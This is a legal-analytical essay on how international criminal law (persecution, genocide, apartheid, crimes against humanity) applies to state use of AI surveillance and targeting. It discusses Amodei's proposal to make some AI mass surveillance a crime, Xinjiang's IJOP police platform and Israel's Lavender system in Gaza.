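The International Criminal Court had 125 member states in July 2026, according to AFP's *ICC member states decide fate of embattled prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). China, the United States, Russia, India, Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Myanmar and North Korea are not members. The first four include the largest military powers and the leading developers of AI.

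The International Criminal Court can normally act only if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the accused is a national of a member state. In 2020 its prosecutors declined to examine China's treatment of Uyghurs inside China because China is not a member. Palestine is a member, so the Court claims jurisdiction over what Israelis do in Gaza and the West Bank, which Israel disputes.

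The Court can have jurisdiction over a non-member's officials if part of their crime takes place in a member state. Myanmar's army drove some 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, a member, and in 2019 the Court's judges allowed an investigation because crossing the border was part of the crime of deportation. In their draft, the prosecutors applied the same reasoning to computers, citing a 2024 English appeal ruling, *Shehabi v Bahrain*, that someone who manipulates a computer in Britain from abroad is acting in Britain. If the example state hacked the phones of exiles living in a member state, it would expose its officials to prosecution, even if the Court had no jurisdiction over the camps at home. Data merely passing through a member's cables would not be enough. The draft mentions cloud computing as conduct that may take place in several countries at once, so a government takes a legal risk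 if it reads its minority's messages on servers in a member state rather than on servers at home.

The UN Security Council can also refer a situation in a non-member state to the Court, as it did for Darfur in 2005. In 2025 the judges convicted the former militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman on 27 counts, and on 9 December they sentenced him to 20 years. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, notes that this was the first conviction in a case referred by the Council and the Court's first for gender-based persecution. But China, Russia and the United States can each veto a referral, and in 2014 China and Russia vetoed one for Syria.

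National courts sometimes prosecute crimes against humanity when the ICC cannot. These crimes exist in customary law independently of the Rome Statute, as Wilmshurst and colleagues point out, and many states have written them into their own codes. In 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer, Anwar Raslan, to life in prison for crimes against humanity, although Syria is not an ICC member. Raslan had moved to Germany, but an official who stays in a state outside the ICC's jurisdiction is unlikely to be prosecuted by any of these routes.

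### Genocide without killing

Under the *Elements of Crimes*, one victim is enough for any of the four acts of genocide other than killing, such as preventing births or taking children. The act must also either fit a manifest pattern of similar acts against the group or be capable of destroying the group by itself. Forcibly taking one child from the example state's minority could therefore support a genocide charge if the official who took the child intended to destroy the group and others were doing the same.

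Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, and international judges hold that "destroy" means physical or biological destruction. An official who only wants a minority to abandon its language and religion therefore does not have genocidal intent. In the *Krstić* case, over the massacre at Srebrenica, the Yugoslav tribunal reasoned that the Genocide Convention's drafters had dropped cultural genocide, so judges could not convict people under a definition that states had declined to adopt. The International Court of Justice agreed in 2007.

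Taking a group's children can harm the group biologically even though the children survive. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 2015, in Croatia's case against Serbia, that a group that loses its children may lose its capacity to renew itself. The trial judges in *Krstić* also accepted attacks on a group's culture as some evidence of intent, since someone who attacks a group's mosques while killing its men may intend to destroy the group physically.

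A minority of judges read "destroy" more broadly. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, dissenting in the *Krstić* appeal, argued that the listed acts must be physical or biological but the intended destruction need not be. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted in 2000 that a person can intend to destroy a group as a social unit, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2007 that this was a reasonable reading of German law. The broader view is closer to Lemkin's original idea, but it makes the line between genocide and forced assimilation depend on how much of a group's social life has to disappear. That threshold is hard to specify in advance for people who could be imprisoned for crossing it.

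On the narrow reading, the example state's camps are probably not genocide. Torture there could cause serious bodily or mental harm, but the International Court of Justice infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. A government that releases 149,040 detainees alive after making them renounce their faith can plausibly say that it wanted obedient subjects, although it would then be admitting to persecution.

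The case changes if the state also prevents births. Suppose it merges clinic records with its surveillance files, lists all the women in the minority who have two children and orders doctors to sterilise them. The prosecutors accept in their draft that digital technology can be part of such a programme, though they think it unlikely that anyone would commit genocide mainly by digital means. Suppose too that the minority of 2 million had 32,000 births and 14,000 deaths a year before the programme. If births fall to 16,000, the minority still grows by 2,000 a year, and the government can claim to be slowing its growth. If they fall to 8,000, it shrinks by 6,000 a year, or 0.3 percent. At that rate it would take more than two centuries to halve, although an ageing population would speed up the decline.

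Biological destruction is slow. A court that waited for population figures to show it would wait for generations, so it would have to look at what officials intended. An order that exempted the majority, or a planning document that set a target for the minority's future size, would be better evidence of that intent than the number of births in the first year.

Wilmshurst and colleagues note that a few countries, including Bangladesh, Colombia, Ethiopia and Poland, have laws that extend genocide to groups the Convention does not cover, such as political groups. In some of those countries, a state that set out to destroy a group of dissidents could be committing genocide, while elsewhere the same conduct is murder, extermination or persecution.

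### Apartheid and other inhumane acts

The Rome Statute defines apartheid as inhumane acts committed within an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another, and intended to maintain that regime. The definition fits South Africa's pass laws, which fall outside the typologies of mass killing.

Suppose the example state closes its camps and gives every member of the minority a daily score that determines whether they may leave their district, rent a flat or apply for a government job, while the majority needs no score. If the government means to keep the minority in this position permanently, the system resembles apartheid. If it means to assimilate the minority into the majority, the system does not, because success would end the group distinction on which the system depends.

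A charge of apartheid could fail because of how a court defines "racial." In *Akayesu* (1998), the UN tribunal for Rwanda defined a racial group by hereditary physical traits. Under that definition, the crime would not cover a minority that looks like the majority. The 1965 international convention against racial discrimination uses a broader definition that includes descent and national or ethnic origin. No international court has convicted anyone of apartheid, so it remains unsettled which definition would apply.

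Article 7 ends with "other inhumane acts", a category for conduct that is as serious as the listed crimes but does not fall under any of them. The perpetrator must cause great suffering, or serious injury to the body or to mental or physical health. In their draft, the prosecutors suggested that this category might apply to someone who deliberately hacked and leaked very sensitive data, such as records of psychological or reproductive treatment.

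The category of "other inhumane acts" fits covert surveillance poorly. People who do not know that the state is reading their messages do not suffer from it, so the charge becomes weaker as the state hides the system better. Persecution does not have this problem, because people can lose a right without noticing. "Other inhumane acts" is more useful where the state wants people to know they are being watched. If the state sent each member of a minority a weekly transcript of their private conversations, and doctors recorded a wave of breakdowns and suicide attempts, a prosecutor could charge the injuries under this category. Those injuries might also supply the connection that persecution requires, even if nobody went to prison.

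### Amodei's proposal

In most cases, then, surveillance is a crime against humanity only as part of something else. Amodei wants some of it to be a crime in its own right. His argument, which he does not set out formally, has six steps:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, and could read and interpret all electronic communications, and perhaps spoken ones as well.
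2. A government could use it to identify its critics and suppress opposition before it grows.
3. Repression would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders.
4. People living under such a government might never be able to escape or overthrow it.
5. Existing law is not designed to prevent this. It would probably be constitutional, for example, for the American government to record every conversation in public places, because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, offers little protection there. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings.
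6. A strong international norm could restrain governments. Democracies should first ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at their own citizens, then use that precedent to build a taboo abroad.

He concludes that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity, along with mass propaganda by such AI and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons.

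The fourth step matters most, because it explains why watching people could be as grave as imprisoning them. It has little historical support so far, since even the Stasi could not save East Germany's government in 1989. Amodei can reply that the officials there held back from using force and that machines would not. The fourth step therefore depends on the third, which today's software satisfies only in part, since people still make the arrests.

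The fifth step is easier to test. The table compares the original example state with four variations.

| What the state does | Persecution under the Rome Statute? | What a separate crime would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the minority's messages and detains 150,000 people | Yes, very probably | Little |
| Reads the minority's messages and denies passports and jobs to the 300,000 it flags, but detains nobody | Probably not, because there is no connected crime | A conviction for the surveillance itself |
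| Reads everyone's messages and imprisons critics | Yes, for the critics, on political grounds | Protection for everyone else it watches |
| Reads everyone's messages and imprisons nobody, because nobody dares to object | No | The only available charge |
| Reads 500 suspects' messages with a judge's warrant | No | Nothing, if the definition is sound |

Wilmshurst and colleagues conclude that "no new law is required" for the core international crimes when people commit them by digital means. This is right for the example state as it stands, but their claim concerns crimes that the Rome Statute already lists, and Amodei is worried about a government that no longer needs to commit them. A state that frightens its opponents into silence has no camps that a prosecutor could connect to its surveillance, so there is less to charge as the surveillance becomes more effective.

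The clearest gap in the crime of persecution is surveillance of everyone alike. Persecution requires a targeted group, and a government that reads every citizen's messages has not singled one out. In the Taliban warrants, the judges noted that the Taliban had imposed some rules on the whole population, but they based the charge on the rights taken from women and girls because of their gender. Other crimes against humanity, such as torture, do not require discrimination. If complete surveillance is grave enough to be a crime, there is no obvious reason why applying it to everyone should make it lawful.

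Ordinary policing is the hardest thing to exclude from a definition of misuse. Domestic legality cannot be the test, since the worst governments can make their abuses legal. Better criteria would be whether officials used the system to find and suppress people for their opinions or identity, whether anyone independent could stop them, and whether the people they watched had any way to avoid it or appeal. Police who read 500 suspects' messages with a judge's warrant would be acceptable on all three criteria.

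Amodei's position makes the drafting harder. He supports giving AI to the intelligence services of democracies but firmly opposes its use for surveillance of their own citizens. The law on crimes against humanity protects "any civilian population", at home or abroad. Exempting foreign surveillance from the crime would let an army read every message in a territory it occupies, but including it might criminalise some of the intelligence work he wants democracies to do. A test based on suppression would separate that work from an occupier's surveillance in most cases, because an agency that reads foreigners' messages to learn about a missile programme is not trying to silence them.

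The risk of diluting the term "crimes against humanity" is real but easy to overstate, because the category already includes imprisonment, persecution and apartheid, none of which requires a death. Vagueness is the greater danger. Amodei wrote that surveillance should be a crime "in some cases", but Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026) omitted this qualification and reported that large-scale AI surveillance should be considered a crime against humanity. By that standard, many governments that intercept communications in bulk, including several democracies, would be criminals, and they would be unlikely to support a taboo they were already breaking.

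States could close part of the gap by changing persecution, a crime that courts already know how to try, instead of creating a new one. If they dropped its connection requirement, as the Yugoslav tribunal did, a prosecutor could charge the second case in the table, although judges would still have to find the loss of rights severe. Only the surveillance of a whole population would then need a new offence, and no government has yet built a system as complete as the one Amodei describes. An amendment to the Rome Statute would bind only the member states that accepted it.

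### The crimes against humanity treaty

States have a chance to change the definition of persecution in a separate treaty on crimes against humanity. Genocide has had its own convention since 1948, but crimes against humanity have none (Human Rights Watch, *Recommendations for the International Convention on Prevention and Punishment*, 2025). In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate one. The talks start from draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2019, and a conference will meet for three weeks in 2028 and another three in 2029.

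The Commission's draft copies most of the Rome Statute's definition of persecution. It keeps the connection requirement but narrows it slightly, since the other crime must be one of the listed crimes against humanity and not, for example, a war crime. The draft contains no crime of mass surveillance, but it leaves countries free to adopt broader definitions in their own law.

Negotiators settled nothing about persecution in 2026. A preparatory committee met in New York from 19 to 30 January, and governments had until 30 April to propose amendments for a compiled text that goes to the conference. *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes Against Humanity* (Pezzano, 2026) examines how the proposals would affect the duty to prevent these crimes. Campaigners also want to widen the definition of apartheid. ECCHR, a human rights group in Berlin, has asked states to add gender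 apartheid, citing the oppression of women and girls in Afghanistan. A government that wanted the treaty to cover surveillance without camps could ask the conference to delete the connection requirement.

Even with the present definition, the Commission's draft treaty would require states to prevent crimes against humanity as well as punish them, so they could not wait for deaths before acting. If the example state joined, it could face a case before the International Court of Justice over its camps, unless it had opted out of the clause allowing such cases. If it stayed out, its ministers would still risk prosecution when they travelled, because every country in the treaty would have to prosecute suspects found on its territory or hand them over to a country or court that would.

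## The definitions applied to Xinjiang and Gaza

Real cases are harder to classify than the example state, because the accused governments dispute the facts and control access to much of the evidence. Xinjiang, in north-western China, is mainly a case of surveillance and detention, while Gaza is a case of killing. By most accounts, officials in both places used software to select people, but the official findings depend far more on what police, doctors and soldiers did to them.

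### The police platform in Xinjiang

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has carried out mass detentions in Xinjiang, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. It calls this the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism and justifies it by citing attacks such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. One of the campaign's main tools is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines records about residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate.

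Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed account of the platform's rules. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers could read the code and rebuild many of the screens, but they had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they learned little about how the central system works.

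Officials use the app to record details as small as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car, and link everything to a national identity number. The platform also receives data from security cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries, and from devices that log nearby phones and computers. Officials collect much of the data by hand. From 2014 the regional authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit residents at home, and many of these officials later carried the app.

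The app treats many lawful habits as grounds for suspicion:

- using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks;
- using more electricity than normal;
- using a phone registered to someone else;
- leaving one's registered area without police permission, or staying abroad "too long";
- avoiding the neighbours or the front door;
- donating to a mosque, or preaching the Quran without authorisation;
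- having a relative who has a new phone number or foreign links.

Little of this requires AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seems to work by simple if-then rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, the platform instructs an officer to investigate. The researchers could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced analysis, and they thought it might be cruder than the authorities advertised.

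### What the software did and what officials did

The platform flagged people, and officials decided what happened to them. An officer who received a flag might question the person, search their phone and file a report. Other officials then reviewed lists of suspects and chose whom to detain, under instructions that anyone "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put 706 in criminal detention, together 67 percent of those flagged. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. The conduct that got people flagged was mostly legal. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in 2019 as part of the China Cables.

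Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) examines a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. Police noticed one of them, whom the organisation called Ms. T, because the platform had reported four calls from a foreign number. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. The software had recorded the calls correctly, but officials had decided that a call from abroad was suspicious, and then that it justified detaining her.

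This division of labour matters for persecution, which requires that officials choose their victims because of a group's identity. The people in the camps were overwhelmingly Turkic Muslims, but China could argue that the system was neutral, because most of the conduct on the app's list has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion and the platform collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, including Han Chinese residents. Neutral rules can still disproportionately flag Turkic Muslims in practice, since Uyghurs and Kazakhs are more likely than Han residents to have family in Turkey or Kazakhstan. The detentions are better evidence of discrimination than the code.

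### How many people China detained

Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to one million people in the camps, which would be about 8 percent of the region's Turkic Muslims. China has never published a figure, so the estimates rest on interviews, satellite images and leaked reports. Later evidence supports the order of magnitude. In 2022 a group of news organisations published files from police computers that list 22,762 residents of Konasheher county, more than 12 percent of its adults, as held in camps or prisons in 2017 and 2018. The same rate across the region would mean over 1.2 million detainees, although Konasheher is in the mostly Uyghur south, where the campaign was harshest.

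Chinese officials first denied that the camps existed, then described them as vocational training centres for people influenced by extremism. In December 2019 the regional governor announced that all the trainees had "graduated". The government also said that year that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Even if all of them were terrorists, the camps held up to 77 people for each one arrested.

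The authorities seem to have moved many detainees from the camps to prisons. Prosecutors in Xinjiang charged more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, according to official statistics. Nobody outside the government has a reliable count of those still in prison in 2026. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised remained in place, and in January 2026 a group of independent UN experts reported that officials were still coercing Uyghurs and other minorities into work programmes. Recent evidence about surveillance is more limited and concerns plans more than results. In 2025, for example, OpenAI found a proposal for a tool that would send a warning when "high-risk" Uyghurs travelled.

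### The UN human rights office and China's reply

The UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. The office's staff had interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge and checked their accounts against Chinese laws, statistics and leaked documents. They found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention at least from 2017 to 2019, and considered the allegations of torture and sexual violence credible. They concluded that the detentions, together with wider restrictions on fundamental rights, "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

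The office did not mention genocide as a possibility. It described the IJOP and treated mass surveillance as a violation of privacy, but its passage on international crimes concerns arbitrary and discriminatory detention. The conclusion in that passage would have been the same if police had drawn up the same lists by hand.

China attached a 131-page reply, which said that the assessment relied on lies invented by anti-China forces, that China's measures were lawful counter-terrorism, and that Xinjiang had had no terrorist attack since 2016. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment. The vote is a sign of China's diplomatic influence but doesn't show whether the assessment's evidence was sound.

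China's reply doesn't answer the main finding. A government may detain people suspected of planning attacks, but it must charge them and give them access to a lawyer and a judge. The people in the camps were not charged and had no access to either. The absence of attacks also can't show that detaining people for phone calls prevented any.

### The Uyghur Tribunal's reasoning on births

The Uyghur Tribunal was a private panel in London with no legal powers, set up at the request of the president of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation. Its chair, Geoffrey Nice, had led the prosecution of Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president. China refused to take part and imposed sanctions on Nice. In December 2021 the Tribunal found crimes against humanity, including torture, proved beyond reasonable doubt. It found no evidence of mass killing, but concluded that China had committed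 genocide by preventing births.

The Tribunal's argument began with the prevention of births, an act that the Genocide Convention lists. Doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 inhabitants in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole, and women described forced abortions and forced fitting of contraceptive devices. The region's birth rate fell from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. The Tribunal reasoned that the policy would make future generations of Uyghurs much smaller than they would otherwise have been, that this amounted to destroying part of the group, and that China's leaders had intended it.

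China answers that it simply began to enforce the same family planning rules for everyone, and that the number of Uyghurs in Xinjiang rose from 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020. But the 2017 rules allowed two children in towns and three in the countryside, which minorities had already been allowed. The limits changed only for Han, while Uyghurs saw a change in how severely the limits were enforced. The population figures cover a whole decade, and the crackdown took up only the last few years of it.

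The argument about destruction is the weakest part of the Tribunal's case. The Tribunal drew on work by the researcher Adrian Zenz, who estimated that birth prevention would cut the minority population of southern Xinjiang in 2040 by between 2.6 and 4.5 million, from a projected 13.1 million to between 8.6 and 10.5 million. The population when he wrote was about 9.5 million, so his estimate ranges from a 9 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. The "destruction" is measured against a forecast rather than the existing population. Preventing births with the required intent is genocide even if a group survives, but a court would ask whether the intent was to destroy the group or to make it easier to govern, and these figures are compatible with both.

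No court is likely to rule on Xinjiang soon. China's reservation to the Genocide Convention keeps disputes about the treaty out of the International Court of Justice, and China is not a member of the International Criminal Court.

### Xinjiang under the four categories

Persecution fits best, since officials deprived hundreds of thousands of people of liberty, privacy and religious freedom because of their identity. The imprisonment is the connected crime that the Rome Statute requires.

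Some deaths in Xinjiang are also democide under Rummel's definition, which covers deaths from torture (clause 2.3) and from camp conditions (clause 2.1). Former detainees describe beatings and denial of medical care, and a police officer told Radio Free Asia in 2019 that at least 150 people had died in one camp in Kuchar county within six months. The total number of deaths is unknown. Democide does not cover most of what happened in Xinjiang, because most detainees survived.

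Evidence of a mass killing in Xinjiang is lacking. A death count alone would not prove one, because roughly 2 in every thousand working-age adults die each year without any mistreatment. Among a million detainees, that would be about 2,000 deaths a year, twice the Early Warning Project's threshold of 1,000. Investigators would need to know how many additional deaths the camps caused, and China has not released the figures needed to calculate this.

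### Lavender and the Israeli military's denial

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. About 1,200 people died, most of them civilians, and the attackers took some 250 hostages. Under Rummel's definition this was democide too, since clause 3a treats a group that controls a territory and its people as a government. Israel responded with a war in Gaza. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in a +972 Magazine essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, that Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 dead by February 2026. He adds that Israeli military officials, after long disputing the ministry's figures, reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000.

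In *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), six Israeli intelligence officers said that the army's Lavender program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war. An officer might spend about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army often struck at night, when the man's family was also at home, and used another program, "Where's Daddy?", to learn when he had arrived. According to Fortune (2024), the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 bystanders in a strike on a junior fighter.

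Lavender probably uses a form of machine learning called positive-unlabelled learning. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that the program starts from a few confirmed militants. It compares everyone else in Gaza with them, using data such as phone locations, contacts, payments and family ties, and scores each person from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble the militants. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a possible target.

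Abraham's sources said that the program sometimes marked people who only resembled militants, including police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had been given a phone that a militant once used. Officers could lower the threshold if they wanted more targets, which would put more civilians on the list, so the figure of 37,000 depended partly on how many names the army wanted.

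The Israeli military denied the central claim on the day of publication, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). In its full statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that the target meets the requirements of international law. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

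The denial is hard to reconcile with the army's earlier statements. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, the head of data science at the army's Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool that had helped find Hamas commanders during fighting in 2021. He also stressed that people made the decisions. There is therefore good evidence that such software existed, and the main dispute is how carefully officers checked its output in 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the tools have been more about speed than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

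Later evidence mostly supports the officers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli military database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when Gaza's toll stood at 53,000. By that count, fighters would be 17 percent of the dead. The share is probably too low, because the army could not have identified every fighter it killed. Israel has claimed to have killed more than 20,000 fighters, which would be 38 percent of the same toll. The military said the reported figures from the database were wrong.

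In September 2026 a documentary, *Naza*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for expected civilian deaths, added interviews with more officers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers described a targeting system fed by thousands of hacked phones, in which a child saying "daddy's home" could be enough to trigger a strike. In *'NAZA'*, the directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. The officers are anonymous. Abraham also revealed Lavender, so the film is not fully independent of the 2024 investigation. Israel says it has gone to great lengths to spare civilians and that Hamas uses them as human shields, which Hamas denies.

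### What a 10 percent error rate means

Abraham's sources gave an error rate of about 10 percent. On a list of 37,000 names, that is about 3,700 people with a loose connection to an armed group or none at all. The rate must refer to the people on the list, because wrongly marking 10 percent of Gaza's 2.2 million inhabitants would have produced over 200,000 names.

The 3,700 errors amount to less than 0.2 percent of the Palestinians in Gaza who were not militants, so a vendor could truthfully say the system is more than 99.8 percent accurate at clearing innocent people. One name in ten is still wrong, because militants are a small share of the population. The example state's software has the same problem on a larger scale.

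The 10 percent error rate is an estimate from a random sample of several hundred names, which intelligence staff checked by hand before the army approved wide use of Lavender. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 6.5 to 13.5 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. If the army later lowered the threshold for marking someone, the estimate would no longer apply.

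How many of these errors led to deaths depends on how the names were checked. If analysts examined every name properly, as the military says, and caught nine errors in ten, 370 of the 3,700 would remain, about 1 percent of the shortened list. Checking only that the target was a man would catch almost none of them, since most of the people wrongly marked as fighters would also be men.

Not everyone on the list was necessarily killed. If the army had bombed all 37,000 people on it and killed 15 bystanders each time, 555,000 bystanders would have died, nearly eight times the recorded toll of the whole war. Either the army struck only some of the people on the list or it usually killed far fewer bystanders than it allowed.

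The error rate also accounts for less of the harm than most discussion of Lavender implies. If 1,000 strikes on junior targets each killed the target and an average of five bystanders, 5,000 of the 6,000 people killed would be bystanders.

| | Strikes | Targets killed | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target correctly identified | 900 | 900 fighters | 4,500 |
| Target wrongly identified | 100 | 100 civilians | 500 |

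The software's mistakes account for 600 (12 percent) of the 5,100 civilian deaths. The other 4,500 civilians would die even if the software made no mistakes, because officers and their commanders decided to bomb fighters in their homes and accept the deaths of those around them. +972 Magazine reported that specialists in international law and AI warfare likewise attributed the carnage to concerted human decisions, not to machines running out of control.

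### Reckless disregard or a military target

Rummel excluded from democide both noncombatants who die in attacks on military targets and civilians who die because of a navigation or bombing error, unless the attackers recklessly went ahead despite a high risk to civilians. Killing a man because Lavender wrongly marked him resembles a bombing error, so whether his death was democide depends on whether the army was reckless.

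The case for recklessness depends on whether commanders knew about the 10 percent error rate and could easily have reduced it, since human analysts also make mistakes. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, which 155 analysts working eight-hour shifts could finish in a month. An army that relies on a list of people to kill, knows that one name in ten is wrong and won't spend an hour checking each shows the wanton disregard that Rummel describes. If the officers' account is accurate, the people killed after being wrongly marked are victims of democide under clause 2.

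If the military's account is accurate, the deaths of people mistaken for fighters are not democide. Rummel excluded this sort of error, in which an analyst reviews the evidence independently and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the target is a fighter. He applied the same distinction when he judged the CIA drone strike. The military could settle much of this by releasing its records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one.

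Bystanders who died beside real fighters are a harder problem, and there were many more of them. A fighter remains a military target when he is asleep, so the exclusion seems to cover his wife and children if they are killed beside him. Rummel similarly excluded civilians in a village where the enemy had built bunkers underneath. But he also counted wartime killing as democide if international agreements prohibit it, even if the state has not signed them. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Israel has not joined, bans attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Israeli military says it does not carry out such attacks.

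Killing 15 civilians to reach one junior fighter is very hard to defend as proportionate, particularly when a standing permission allows it without a new assessment for each strike. Woodcock and Rehak conclude more broadly that Lavender's design leads to systematic violations of the law of war. The permission is a stronger ground than the design for calling these deaths democide, and it would have been just as unlawful if human analysts had written the target list.

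Other deaths in Gaza did not involve a list. Officers in *Naza* described soldiers killing civilians who entered no-go zones whose boundaries the army had not disclosed. The United Nations said in 2025 that more than 400 Palestinians had died while seeking aid. Israel acknowledged that civilians had been harmed at distribution centres and said it had changed its rules for opening fire. In August 2025 the international body that classifies food emergencies confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City, a finding Israel disputed. Rummel counted the British blockade of Germany in the First World War as democide because it starved civilians indiscriminately. By that standard, deaths from a deliberate restriction of food to Gaza would also be democide.

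### How much AI added in Gaza

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems used for state control, covers the IJOP and Lavender and finds that only Lavender enables fatal outcomes. It attributes Lavender's power to its integration with other military systems, a loose definition of a military target, and the 10 percent margin of error. Only the margin of error is a property of the model, and commanders chose to accept it.

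Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended to kill on a mass scale, and that they could not have done so to the extent they did without AI. An Israeli newspaper reported that two days into the war, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

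The anecdote is partly evidence for the opposite view. Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted the air force to bring down buildings. An air force can do that without software, as the Allies did over Japan. Ben Daniel's second argument, that AI made the bombing look like thousands of separate decisions a lawyer could approve one by one, is more convincing. Software that quickly produces targets removes a reason to stop bombing, and an officer who might refuse to flatten a street may agree to strike 20 named men who live on it.

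### The genocide finding and Israel's rejection

The UN Human Rights Council set up an independent Commission of Inquiry on Israel and the Palestinian territories in 2021. The Commission's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza*, published on 16 September 2025, concludes that Israel has committed genocide in Gaza. The Commission found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, imposing destructive living conditions, and imposing measures to prevent births. It did not find that Israel had committed the fifth, transferring children out of the group.

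The Commission treated statements by Israeli authorities as direct evidence of intent and the pattern of conduct as circumstantial evidence, and held that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. It also found that President Isaac Herzog, Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant had incited genocide. It used the "reasonable grounds" standard, which is common for UN inquiries and lower than the standard courts require to convict.

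Israel's foreign ministry rejected the findings as distorted and false, accused the Commission's three members of acting for Hamas, and called for the Commission's abolition. Israel says that it is fighting Hamas and not the Palestinian people, that it warned civilians to leave areas before attacking, and that it let aid into Gaza. Its accusation against the members does not answer their evidence, but its account of its aims matters, because any other reasonable explanation would rule out an inference of intent. The strongest evidence against that account is the treatment of the whole population, especially the restriction of food, which targeting fighters cannot explain.

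The Commission's conclusions do not mention AI. Evidence about Lavender might help Israel on the question of genocide, because a state that wants to destroy a group as such has little need to score its members individually. A prosecutor could reply that the rest of the group has little protection when the list's threshold can be adjusted and soldiers are permitted to kill whole families along with the people on it. That reply concerns how soldiers used the list, and neither side's case depends on the software itself.

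South Africa sued Israel at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention in December 2023. In 2024 the Court made three binding orders to protect Palestinians in Gaza while the case continues, but these orders do not decide whether genocide took place. South Africa must file its next arguments by November 2027 and Israel by May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026), so a judgment before 2030 is unlikely.

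Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 South Africa gave the Court a dossier alleging that Israel had not complied with the three orders. The dossier went to a committee of judges that, as Hürriyet Daily News' *South Africa says Israel failed to comply with ICJ orders* describes, can examine such information and recommend to the full Court how to respond.

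### Persecution and mass killing in Gaza

In November 2024, International Criminal Court judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant for the war crime of starvation and the crimes against humanity of murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men had deprived Gaza's civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity, and had targeted them on political or national grounds. Israel rejects the charges and the Court's jurisdiction. The case concerns supplies, so it also does not depend on the use of Lavender.

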